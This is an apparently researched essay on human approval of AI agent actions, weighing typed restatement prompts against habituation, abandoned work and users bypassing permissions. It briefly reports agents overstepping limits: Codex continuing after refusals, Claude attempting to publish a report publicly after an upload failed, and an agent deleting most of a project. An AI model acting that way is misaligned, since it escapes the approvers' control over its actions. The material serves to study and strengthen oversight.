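Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question most effectively reduced overreliance, which here means accepting work that contains an error. But the only significant difference was between the assumptions group, which accepted the least faulty work, and the what-if group, which accepted the most. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the assumptions question works better than the what-if question, but little evidence that asking either works better than asking no question.

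A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, is harder to interpret. It puts the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group at 0.45 times those in the group with no question, which would mean the question did harm. But it ranks the four groups in the opposite order to the raw results. It also reverses which tasks were harder, although everyone who finished had done the same five. The labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback may have been swapped in the analysis, which would explain both reversals. In that case, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of inaccurate feedback. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures which reading is correct.

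The researchers also watched 12 other people work through some of the tasks while thinking aloud. Some had focused on the draft and looked at parts of the plan only when a question required it. One participant didn't know where to start checking until the assumptions question led them back to a particular step, where they saw that the AI had assumed access to information that the source material didn't contain.

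Asking what an action assumes might expose a mistake that a correct restatement would repeat. For example, a user who wrongly thinks the company has retired the `shop-prod` database might be asked what deleting it assumes, pick "nobody uses this database any more", and then decide to check. No experiment has tried this with an agent's commands, and someone who is certain of the assumption may see no reason to check it.

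### When extra thinking doesn't help

Earlier evidence for forcing functions came from people who received AI advice on separate decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing functions with two kinds of simple explanation in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing functions may withhold the AI's advice for a time or make people commit to their own answer first, much as re-entry does when the software hides the agent's proposal. They reduced overreliance compared with the explanations. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, they helped most among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, so an employer can't assume that every approver would benefit as much.

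In a larger experiment on psychiatric emergencies, 373 people judged the risk of violence with recommendations from a biased AI (Vejandla and colleagues, 2026, cited in *AI Watchdog* by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Thinking harder about one case may not reveal this kind of error. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, an earlier experiment on similar decisions, participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Calling the police could be reasonable in any one case, and the bias would show only across many cases. By contrast, someone reviewing a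 faulty plan can find the error by comparing the plan with the task, and someone approving a deletion can check whether the database is the one they meant.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* found that a biased AI swayed people when it recommended what to do, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence. An approval prompt that describes the action might therefore leave people freer to disagree than one that also recommends approval.

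### Explaining the action in one's own words

In the most open version of restatement, the approver writes what the action will do, with no list of options to guess from, and a language model grades the answer against the agent's call. The model can accept "get rid of the live shop database" for a command that deletes `shop-prod`, which exact matching would reject. It should not accept "delete the database", because that leaves out the critical detail.

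Writing an answer does not necessarily make people more careful. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a program that monitors chatbot conversations and warns the user about manipulation. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to steer some of their decisions. People without the program followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. The figure fell to 53.7% with real-time warnings, but was 63.0% when people also had to write a reply to each warning.

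The group that wrote replies did not differ significantly from either of the others. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Participants also reflected on a warning in their replies, and nobody graded them, so the experiment is only weak evidence about what would happen if approvers had to explain an action correctly.

A grader would also make errors. The model that detected manipulation in the same experiment agreed with the script 92% of the time when the researchers were choosing between models, but only about 80% of the time in use. Detecting manipulation is harder than comparing a sentence with a command, and newer models would probably do better, but the drop is a reason to measure a grader's accuracy on real approvals.

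Even a fairly accurate grader could frustrate approvers. Suppose that 90 of every 100 explanations are correct, and that the grader judges 92% of each kind correctly. It would reject about nine of the ten incorrect explanations, but also about seven of the correct ones. At 80% accuracy, it would reject eight incorrect explanations and 18 correct ones, so most rejections would be unfair and approvers would have good reason to ignore them.

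The approver also has to write a sentence and wait for it to be checked. If that took 17 seconds (an invented figure), 50 approvals would take about 14 minutes, not counting second attempts.

Approvers in a hurry could paraphrase the agent's explanation instead of reading the command. If the explanation didn't match the command, the grader might notice, but software could find the mismatch sooner by comparing the two before showing the approver anything.

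## How restating becomes automatic

People who respond to the same thing in the same way often enough stop deciding what to do. Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, call this an interface habit, a fast, automatic response to a stable cue in the software. One-click approval lends itself to such habits, and restating can become one too. Someone who types `delete` into the same box every day eventually types it as one practised movement, and the box accepts it whether or not they have looked at the rest of the screen. This is a rote restatement, a correct one that the approver produces without thinking about its content.

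Copying can become automatic even when the words change, because people can reproduce the letters without understanding the words. Skilled copy typists can type a page accurately and remember little of its content. An approver who copies `shop-prod` has to see the letters but doesn't have to think about the customers who use that database.

Asking for a reason doesn't help much if the software accepts any text. When hospital software makes doctors type a reason for overriding a drug warning but checks only that the box isn't empty, they can enter a full stop or "ok". An approver could answer an agent's "Why should this go ahead?" in the same way.

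### The flaps on Delta Flight 1141

Airline crews restate settings aloud from checklists, and they can do this by rote too. On 31 August 1988, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed while taking off from Dallas-Fort Worth. Aviation Safety Network records 14 deaths among the 108 people on board. The crew had been waiting in a long queue with one engine shut down to save fuel. They had restarted it and were running their checklists when the controller unexpectedly moved them ahead of other aircraft, then cleared them for take-off 30 seconds later.

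One item on the checklist was the flaps, the panels that extend from a wing to give more lift at low speed. Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXIV* quotes the cockpit recording from the official accident report. The flight engineer read out "flaps", and the first officer answered "Fifteen, fifteen, green light", meaning that the flaps were at 15 degrees and the matching panels on the front of the wing were out. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew had not set them for take-off. A warning should have sounded when the crew advanced the throttles, but it didn't.

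Fifteen degrees may have been the airline's usual take-off setting, so the first officer probably gave the usual answer without reading the instruments. A sound recording can't prove where the first officer was looking, and the crew were also in a hurry. Still, the answer that would have been right on a normal flight was wrong on this one, and nobody checked it against the instruments.

At an approval prompt, software can make that comparison, so the effect of a habit depends on what the approver has got used to typing. Suppose an agent has deleted and rebuilt `shop-staging` many times, with approval, and now wrongly proposes to delete `shop-prod`:

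| What the approver types from habit | What the software does |
|---|---|
| `delete`, as always | Accepts it |
| `shop-staging`, the usual name | Rejects it, so the approver has to look again |
| Whatever name is on the screen | Accepts `shop-prod` |

The habit of typing the usual name would help, because the software would reject that name when the target changed. But an approver who deals with many targets is more likely to learn to copy whatever is on the screen, which the software would always accept.

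### Twenty-two dialogs and a changed instruction

The best evidence that typing resists habituation comes from the third experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which 872 people finished. Workers on Mechanical Turk were asked to answer a pop-up dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. One line of the dialog gave the number of dialogs dismissed so far, written out in words, and only the Yes button worked. People in the typing group had to retype that line before they could press Yes.

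After two and a half minutes, or about 22 dialogs for people using the slower designs, the line changed to an instruction to press No to finish the study early, and the No button began to work. The researchers counted how many people pressed No the first time they saw this instruction.

| Design | Pressed No the first time |
|---|---|
| Plain dialog, for two and a half minutes | 14% |
| Plain dialog, 22 times | 13% |
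| Line in yellow on black, for two and a half minutes | 15% |
| Line in yellow on black, 22 times | 19% |
| Animated highlight, with a wait before Yes works | 59% |
| Moving the mouse pointer across the line before Yes works | 58% |
| Retyping the line before Yes works | 73% |

People can dismiss a plain dialog quickly, so those shown it repeatedly for two and a half minutes saw it far more than 22 times. They did about as badly as those who saw it 22 times, which suggests that most of the harm from repetition happens early. Colour helped little once people had got used to the dialog, although it had reduced suspicious installations when people saw the dialog only once.

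The 27% of the typing group who didn't press No may be the clearest example of copying without understanding. The Yes button stayed disabled until they had retyped the line, so they must have typed an instruction to press No and then pressed Yes. A few may have understood the instruction and carried on anyway, as one participant did because the task was fun.

Several features of the experiment favoured typing. The number changed every time and the wording alternated between two sentences, so nobody could type the line from memory. People can type a fixed word such as `delete` without looking at the screen, and the experiment gives no reason to think it would resist habituation. The change was also easy to notice because a completely new sentence replaced the old one, whereas `shop-prod` differs from `shop-staging` by one word and appears in the same place.

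People who had to type also had more reason to want the task to end. The researchers acknowledge that annoyance may have led some of them to try the No button as soon as it worked. The new line also told people exactly what to do, unlike a database name.

### What the replications found

Everyone in that experiment saw many dialogs before the line changed, so it couldn't show how much repetition had reduced attention. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated it in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), with some groups that saw only one or three dialogs first. With the plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third as repetition increased. It didn't fall when people had to type the line or move the pointer across it.

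Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran part of this experiment using the original software. They tested the plain dialog and the pointer design, and printed the 2014 counts beside their own:

| Design | Dialogs before the change | Pressed No, 2014 | Pressed No, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 50 of 106 (47%) | 28 of 99 (28%) |
| Plain | 3 | 43 of 107 (40%) | 23 of 104 (22%) |
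| Plain | 20 | 24 of 114 (21%) | 14 of 94 (15%) |
| Pointer | 1 | 61 of 106 (58%) | 51 of 93 (55%) |
| Pointer | 3 | 65 of 113 (58%) | 41 of 93 (44%) |
| Pointer | 20 | 59 of 107 (55%) | 32 of 87 (37%) |

The 2014 figures for the plain dialog fall by a little more than half over 20 dialogs. The threefold drop presumably includes the group that answered dialogs for two and a half minutes, a group the rerun left out.

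In 2014 the pointer design barely lost any of its effect, but in the rerun the share of people who noticed fell by a third. The design still did much better than the plain dialog. Busse and colleagues suggest that the workers on Mechanical Turk may have changed since then. They also couldn't reproduce one of the original statistical tests from the published numbers.

The pointer design did better in their second experiment, in which wrong answers cost people money. With the plain dialog, seeing 20 routine dialogs first instead of one raised the share of wrong choices by about 16 percentage points. Moving the pointer removed nearly all of that increase.

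Nobody in the rerun had to type, so the finding that repetition doesn't make typing less effective rests on the 2014 experiment. The rerun is still a reason for caution, because it showed that repetition did weaken the only other design that had seemed immune. But typing may well hold up better under repetition, because people can learn to sweep a pointer across a line without reading it, while retyping a line that keeps changing forces them to look at the letters.

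### Days and weeks instead of minutes

People using an agent at work may answer its prompts for months, and studies that last longer than a few minutes are less encouraging than shorter ones. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. They saw 260 images a day, including 40 computer warnings that each appeared four times, and rated how serious each warning was. Activity in the parts of the brain that process vision fell as the warnings repeated. Eye tracking showed that the average number of points people looked at in each image also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

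To measure what people did, the same researchers then built an app store for Android phones, which 102 students used to download and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started.

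When the permission warning always looked the same, students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. Each student saw about 71 warnings over the study, fewer than five a day. Refusals by Anthropic's testers fell within a single session, but spreading prompts over days doesn't prevent such a decline, even when people know exactly what to refuse and should refuse about a third of the time.

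Habituation may not explain all of the fall. A student who refused an app had to find another one to rank, so some may have become impatient. Students may also have noticed that nothing bad happened when they accepted. Both explanations would also apply to someone approving an agent's actions, who wants the task finished and rarely sees any harm from pressing Allow.

However, the students only had to tap. No experiment appears to have followed people for weeks as they typed what they were approving, so it is unclear whether typing would slow this decline or just add work. The most encouraging evidence, though indirect, comes from the hospital dialog that made clinicians wait 2.5 seconds, which kept most of its effect for two years. It showed different patient details each time but required no typing.

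### Habits that spread from other prompts

People can also be habituated to a prompt they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small notice reported their score and they had to press "continue". After either the first or the fifteenth picture, a browser security warning appeared instead of the notice.

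One warning, a request for the user's location, looked much like the score notice. The fitted odds imply that about 25% of people accepted it when it came first, compared with 46% when it followed 14 score notices. For a slightly less similar warning about installing a browser extension, the figures were about 25% and 39%, but the evidence for that increase was weaker. Acceptance did not change significantly for two warnings that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs inside the file).

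Tiredness doesn't seem to explain this. Some people saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and those who saw it after 14 notices didn't respond significantly faster than those who saw it first. But the warnings differed in more than appearance. Few people accepted the two dissimilar ones even at the start, perhaps because the requests themselves seemed odder.

For an agent, the finding suggests that a prompt about deleting a live database shouldn't look like the prompt for reading a file. Requiring typing for the deletion and a click for the file may help to separate the two prompts. Vance and colleagues suggest testing whether a different way of responding would stop habits from spreading, but they didn't test it. The separation could also wear off, since someone who types `delete` in several cloud services each day might bring that habit to an agent's first typed prompt.

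### Asking for something different each time

One remedy is to vary the detail that the approver has to restate. The approver might have to give the database's name one time, the operation the next and the number of customers after that. No single answer would become routine, but the prompt might cover a correct detail and miss an error in another.

As an invented example, suppose an action has three critical details, and approvers catch an error 60% of the time when the prompt asks for the wrong detail and 20% of the time when it asks for another. Choosing the question at random catches 33% of errors:

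```
(60% + 20% + 20%) / 3 = 33%
```

If errors are equally common in all three details, a prompt that always asks for the database also catches 33% overall, so varying the question catches just as many errors and may slow habituation. But if nearly every error is a wrong database, always asking for the database catches almost 60%. Varying the question would then be worthwhile only if habituation would otherwise reduce that figure to below 33%. A designer with good records of past errors could always ask for the detail most likely to be wrong and occasionally add a second question that varies.

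A related idea is to change how people answer. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, built dialogs that delayed the required input and kept changing its form. According to a summary by Vance and colleagues, users in risky situations ignored warnings less often when the option buttons changed position than when the warnings were conventional. But if the buttons move on an agent's prompt, an approver who presses the usual spot by reflex might refuse a good action or allow a bad one.

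Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón also tried warning people that somebody else could review their answers. This could discourage an approver from typing "ok" as a reason, but someone then has to read the answers, which Busse and colleagues consider too much work for many everyday uses. A company could have a colleague read a small sample, if approvers know these reviews really happen.

### Changing the prompt's appearance

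Changing how a warning looks has the best long-run evidence of the remedies here. In the app-store study, some students saw a warning whose appearance changed each time, using 16 variations, half of them animated. At the start, they refused 87% of risky apps, the same as students whose warning never changed. After three weeks, they still refused 76%, while the other group refused 55%.

They still lost 11 percentage points, and the study ended too soon to show whether the decline would level off. A changing appearance may also draw attention to the prompt but not to the critical detail. The students had a short list of forbidden permissions to look for, whereas an approver has to compare the target with whatever they asked for that day.

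Random changes can also interfere with meaningful signals. If a red background sometimes marks a production database and sometimes appears for variety, approvers will learn that red means nothing. It would be better to reserve red for production and vary other features, such as the layout or how the prompt appears.

### Planting known-bad actions

The software could also show approvers an occasional false proposal, such as a deletion of `shop-prod` when the agent had proposed to delete `shop-staging`. Anthropic showed each of its testers one false proposal to measure how many would refuse it. Regular false proposals could also keep people attentive, because they would see something they should refuse more often and find out when they had missed it.

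The money experiment by Busse and colleagues gives some idea of how much consequences might help. Its 1,236 participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those from an unknown sender. Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned if they accepted a bad message. The smaller reward lowered the share of wrong choices by 12 percentage points and the larger one by 14. People who had more to lose at their first error did slightly better afterwards. (The researchers offered everyone the full amount in the end.)

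These gains are useful but modest, and the participants knew that bad messages were coming. The experiment also changed two things at once, by rewarding correct acceptances and punishing wrong ones. A planted action at work would more likely embarrass an approver than cost them money, and nobody has shown that embarrassment would have the same effect.

Planted actions are more clearly valuable as a measurement. If a typed prompt has become routine, approvers will complete it correctly and then allow the planted action, a failure that ordinary approval records would never reveal. Measuring one person takes many prompts, though. If an approver refuses 12 of 20 planted actions, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. With one planted action in every 50 prompts, collecting those 20 results would take 1,000 prompts. A team could pool its results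 to find out sooner whether the prompt itself is working.

The planted actions have to resemble real errors, or approvers will learn to spot the tests rather than the errors. Swapping one detail of a real proposal for a similar one, such as another database in the same account, would work better than inventing an absurd command. The software must also keep the planted action from running even if the approver approves it, and then show the real proposal as a new prompt.

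Approvers should learn straight away whether an action they refused was a test. Otherwise, someone who refuses a real attempt to delete the live database may assume it was a test, and nobody will look into why the agent proposed the deletion.

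## Delay, abandoned work and approvers who switch the step off

Even if a restatement requirement kept people attentive for months, it would still slow down every harmless action and stop some legitimate ones. It would also give approvers a reason to switch off the approval step, and the agent's actions would then go ahead without their review.

### Minutes a day

The time a restatement takes adds up according to how often the agent asks. Re-entering a patient's details took clinicians about 7 seconds, or 4 once they were used to it. The fullest approval screen tested by Hossain and colleagues took people about 17 seconds longer than the plain one. If an agent's prompts added the same delays, the daily totals would be:

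| Extra time per prompt | 10 prompts a day | 100 prompts a day | 300 prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 40 seconds | 7 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 7 seconds | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 28 minutes | 85 minutes |

Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day in response to permission prompts, so 100 is a realistic number. Clinicians in the hospital trial faced far fewer, so a few seconds each time added almost no time to their day.

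Prompts also tend to come in bursts. One practitioner complained of getting one roughly every 10 seconds. If an agent worked that long between prompts and each restatement took 7 seconds, the approver would spend about 40% of the session restating.

The table leaves out the time people need to return to the work the prompt interrupted. It also omits the time the agent spends waiting for an answer, though one-click prompts also make agents wait. Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people using the automatic check ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Time saved on prompts may explain part of the difference, but people who already produced more code may also have been more likely to choose the automatic check.

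### A drug alert that stopped too much

In the typing experiments, some people abandoned harmless requests but lost little by doing so. The abandoned work mattered more in a hospital trial involving warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Hospital software already warned clinicians about the combination, but they saw so many warnings that they often ignored them.

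Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania therefore built an alert they called a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, it blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to this alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted how often clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes of an alert.

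| Group | Alerts | Clinician did not reorder the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 148 | 20 (13.5%) |
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering with the new alert were 0.12 times the odds under existing practice (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). The university's ethics board had at first rejected the study because the alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the other group would be unethical.

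The same board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the alert group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. None of the four came to harm.

Clinicians dropped 111 of the 194 orders, 85 more than the roughly 26 expected at the rate seen under existing practice. There was about one delayed treatment for every 21 additional orders dropped, assuming that each delayed patient accounted for one alert and that the researchers found every delay. This ratio doesn't show whether patients were better off overall, which would depend on how many bleeds the alert prevented.

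The researchers called a dropped order the "desired response", but about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. By this measure, the alert succeeded whenever a clinician dropped the order, even if the patient urgently needed the drug. Someone testing a restatement requirement could make the same error by counting every refusal as a prevented mistake.

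A restatement would probably deter people less than this alert did. The alert told clinicians that the order was dangerous and made them justify it, whereas an approver would only have to say what the agent was about to do. Demanding alerts can also improve how care is delivered. TechTarget describes a review of hospital alerts in which 11 of the 15 studies that measured this found an improvement.

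If an approver abandons a legitimate agent action, the agent may also try to reach the same goal another way. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still complying with those refusals.

When an agent's first action doesn't go through, its next attempt can be worse. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt. The upload had failed for a technical reason, but an agent might respond similarly when an approver gives up on typing the restatement.

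A restatement prompt could reduce this risk by offering separate buttons for "this is the wrong action" and "I can't deal with this now". If the approver presses the second, the agent should wait instead of looking for another route. Salerno and colleagues make the related suggestion that agents should let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

### How people already avoid one-click prompts

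Many people already avoid even one-click approval for some actions. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start in a bypass mode. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

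Some of these choices are sensible. A rule that lets an agent run a project's tests, for example, saves many pointless clicks. However, Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had a rule allowing an interpreter such as Python. In practice the two kinds of rule allow much the same things, because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives.

It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with allow-rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In the second, about 24% of all users did. The share of users who had written allow-rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

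People may also agree to more than they intend. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt in which Codex requests approval to replace one word in one file. The prompt includes an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Someone who chooses that option has seen only a one-word change, but the agent can then use the command on other files without asking.

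Existing allow-rules could also let an agent avoid a restatement requirement. If a user has allowed all Python commands and the agent deletes `shop-prod` through a Python script, the prompt to type a restatement may never appear. Claude Code's automatic check ignores such broad rules while it is on, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A restatement requirement would need similar protection.

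In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time, while 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept credentials or certain commands off-limits. Others relaxed when the agent worked in an isolated environment where it could do less damage.

Time pressure can override these preferences. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they decided not to read any of the agent's work and only tested it afterwards. Someone working to that kind of deadline would have a strong reason to switch off a prompt that required typing. The participants volunteered and described their own behaviour, so the percentages may not represent practitioners in general.

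Switching off protection for one task can cause harm in another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* mentions a user who disabled Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Of the 290 reports in that analysis, 80 (28%) involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on so they wouldn't have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't show how much more dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions also used it. If about a quarter of all sessions used it, 28% of the reports would be unremarkable. The collection also includes 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

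The effect of switching off an approval prompt depends on what replaces it. A Claude Code user who moves from one-click approval to the automatic check probably gains protection, since the check stopped far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study than the testers did. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most of its apps, so a restatement requirement might now be added to the check. If the requirement annoyed users so much that they bypassed all permissions, they would lose both the restatement step and the check.

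All of these figures describe people avoiding prompts that take one click. No study appears to have measured how many more would switch the prompts off if they had to restate each action. As an invented example, suppose typing a restatement raised the catch rate to 40%, but half of the approvers switched to a mode with no checks. The overall catch rate would fall to 20% if the approvers who switched were otherwise like those who stayed. The loss would be smaller if most of those who switched had been typing without reading, and larger if their agents did the most dangerous work.

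### Calls that pilots leave out

Airline pilots leave out parts of spoken procedures, even though they have no setting that removes them. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports on 60 flights that Berman observed from a spare cockpit seat. Pilots omitted 211 required callouts or made them late. Of these, 140 were "1,000 feet to go", which tells both pilots that the aircraft is approaching its assigned altitude. The crews corrected only 12 of the 211.

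Dismukes and Berman don't say how many callouts the flights required, so we can't calculate the share that pilots missed. For checklists, they estimate that pilots made errors in well under 1% of opportunities. The pilots also knew that someone was watching, so they may have been more careful than usual.

Skipping a call can be reasonable. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, point out that a pilot who is busy climbing or descending may need to answer a controller first. But the call is partly meant to bring a distracted pilot's attention back to the altitude, so pilots who skip it whenever they are busy lose it when they are most likely to need it. An approver dealing with an outage might likewise switch off a typed prompt just as the agent begins working on live systems.

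Pilots may also find it awkward to correct each other. The flying pilot can't tell that a colleague has missed the 1,000-foot call until the altitude alert chimes, and by then a reminder is of little use. A first officer who keeps pointing out harmless omissions could make the cockpit tense. First officers caught 12.1% of the captain's departures from procedure when monitoring, while captains caught 27.9% of the first officer's. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer departures or were less willing to speak up.

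Skipping a step also rarely has visible consequences. On 31 flights that Dismukes and Berman examined more closely, 89% of the departures from procedure had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. After a missed 1,000-foot call, for example, the autopilot still levelled the aircraft correctly. Approvers who turn off a restatement requirement would usually notice no consequences either, because most of the actions an agent proposes are harmless.

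Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined ten hours of air traffic controllers' radio exchanges with pilots flying between airports, from June 2016. Pilots read back the whole instruction and gave their full call sign 74% of the time. A 1993 study had found full read-backs for 71% of instructions.

Closer to airports, read-backs seem to have become more complete. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, studied 50 hours of recordings from five of the busiest US approach-control centres. More than 82% of read-backs were full, up from 60% in a 1996 study. The two studies covered partly different centres, so the improvement may not be that large. But the later recordings came only from busy periods, when a crowded frequency gives pilots less chance to read anything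 back.

A controller is waiting for each read-back, which may help keep pilots giving them. In 8% of the frequency changes that Lennertz and colleagues examined, the pilot didn't answer immediately and the controller had to try again. By contrast, if a pilot misses the 1,000-foot call, the aircraft usually levels off anyway and nobody has to ask for the call.

### Why a workplace rule is harder to leave

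An airline pilot who dislikes a callout still has to use it. The airline writes the procedure and trains crews to follow it, and the other pilot can hear an omission. A Claude Code user can change the permission mode with Shift+Tab, which takes less effort than one restatement, and nobody else has to know. The rates at which pilots give full read-backs, 74% and 82%, are therefore not a safe estimate of how many software users would keep using an optional restatement step.

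The same caution applies to the hospital trial of re-entry, in which clinicians couldn't skip the step. An optional version might have prevented fewer errors, even if it worked just as well for those who left it on.

People don't always follow written rules, as Hamaguchi found with pointing and calling at a construction site. Berman and Dismukes doubt that telling pilots to follow procedures as written will help, because real flights involve interruptions and competing tasks. They advise airlines to watch normal flights and revise procedures that crews can't reliably carry out. An employer introducing restatement could look at which prompts people abandon and change those that mostly stop legitimate work.

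Employers can already control some of these settings. Administrators can set a default permission mode in Claude Code for their organisation, and Garner Health used this to make the automatic check the default for all 550 employees. But to make restatement mandatory, an employer would also have to prevent people from switching to another mode and stop their personal allow-rules from skipping the prompt.

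Someone working alone has no employer to do this. The company that stores the data could require the restatement instead, as GitHub does before it deletes a repository. Changing the agent's settings would then make no difference, as long as the agent couldn't complete the confirmation itself.

Approvers can avoid even a mandatory prompt by running the command themselves. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees already preferred to do deletions by hand. Someone who types the whole command still has to enter the target's name, so they lose little by skipping the prompt. But an approver who pastes the agent's command into another window avoids both the restatement and any automatic check, and the agent's approval records would show only that the request went unanswered.

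## Which agent actions justify a restatement

Typing the name of a database before an agent deletes it takes about as long as typing the name of a scratch file, but losing the database costs far more. A designer can weigh the cost of a restatement against the loss it might prevent with a break-even rule:

```
p × (d1 − d0) × L  >  c × t + (1 − p) × f × B
```

The left side is the expected loss that the restatement prevents, where *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *d0* is the catch rate with the existing prompt, *d1* is the catch rate with the restatement, and *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. The right side is the cost of the restatement. It takes *t* extra seconds at a price of *c* per second, and it makes approvers refuse an extra share *f* of legitimate actions, each worth *B*. The restatement is justified when the left side is larger.

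*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a 1999 paper by Horvitz that applied similar reasoning to deciding when software should act and when it should involve the user.

### A worked example

Suppose an approver's time costs $90 an hour, or 2.5 cents a second, restating takes 10 extra seconds, and one proposed action in 1,000 is wrong. Suppose also that restating doubles the catch rate from 13.6%, the figure for Anthropic's testers, to 27.2%, and causes no false refusals. Over 1,000 actions, restating costs $250 and makes the approver 13.6 percentage points more likely to catch the wrong one. Restating is therefore worth its cost only if the wrong action would cause a loss of more than $250 / 0.136, or about $1,840.

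Apart from the 13.6%, these figures are assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $1,840 |
| 1 action in 100 is wrong | $180 |
| 1 action in 10,000 is wrong | $18,400 |
| Restating takes 4 seconds | $740 |
| Restating takes 17 seconds | $3,130 |
| The catch rate rises only to 20% | $3,910 |
| The catch rate rises by 28.6 points | $870 |
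| Approvers refuse an extra 1% of legitimate actions, each worth $20 | $3,310 |
| 20% of approvers switch the prompt off | $2,450 |
| 40% of approvers switch the prompt off | $5,510 |

People refused the misspelled "Miicr0s0ft" software 28.6 percentage points more often when they had to type the publisher's name. They saw that dialog once, so the figure probably overstates the effect on someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the day.

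The chance of error matters most, because it can easily differ a hundredfold between kinds of action. There seems to be no published figure for ordinary agent use, but a team could estimate it roughly from the actions it has refused or later had to reverse. The chance should also fall as agents improve, which would raise the threshold for requiring a restatement. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts against its latest models, even with permission checks turned off. That rate is per attack, though, and doesn't measure ordinary errors.

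The last two rows assume that everyone used the old prompt and that approvers who switch the new one off have no other check. If *b* is the share who switch it off, the overall catch rate is (1 − *b*) × *d1*. When half switch it off, the rate is 0.5 × 27.2%, or 13.6%, the same as with the old prompt. The catch rate then can't justify the restatement, however large the potential loss. But if that half used an automatic check that blocks 89% of dangerous actions, the overall rate would rise to 58%.

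The rule also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $1,000. A company that couldn't survive losing $1 million may reasonably require a restatement below the threshold.

### Attention as a limited supply

The rule applies to each prompt separately, but a prompt about a harmless action can make the approver less careful with the next one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions, of which 83 needed a person's approval or should not have run. A language model or fixed rules gave each action a risk score, and the software sent those above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. Each review after that lowered the reviewer's reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

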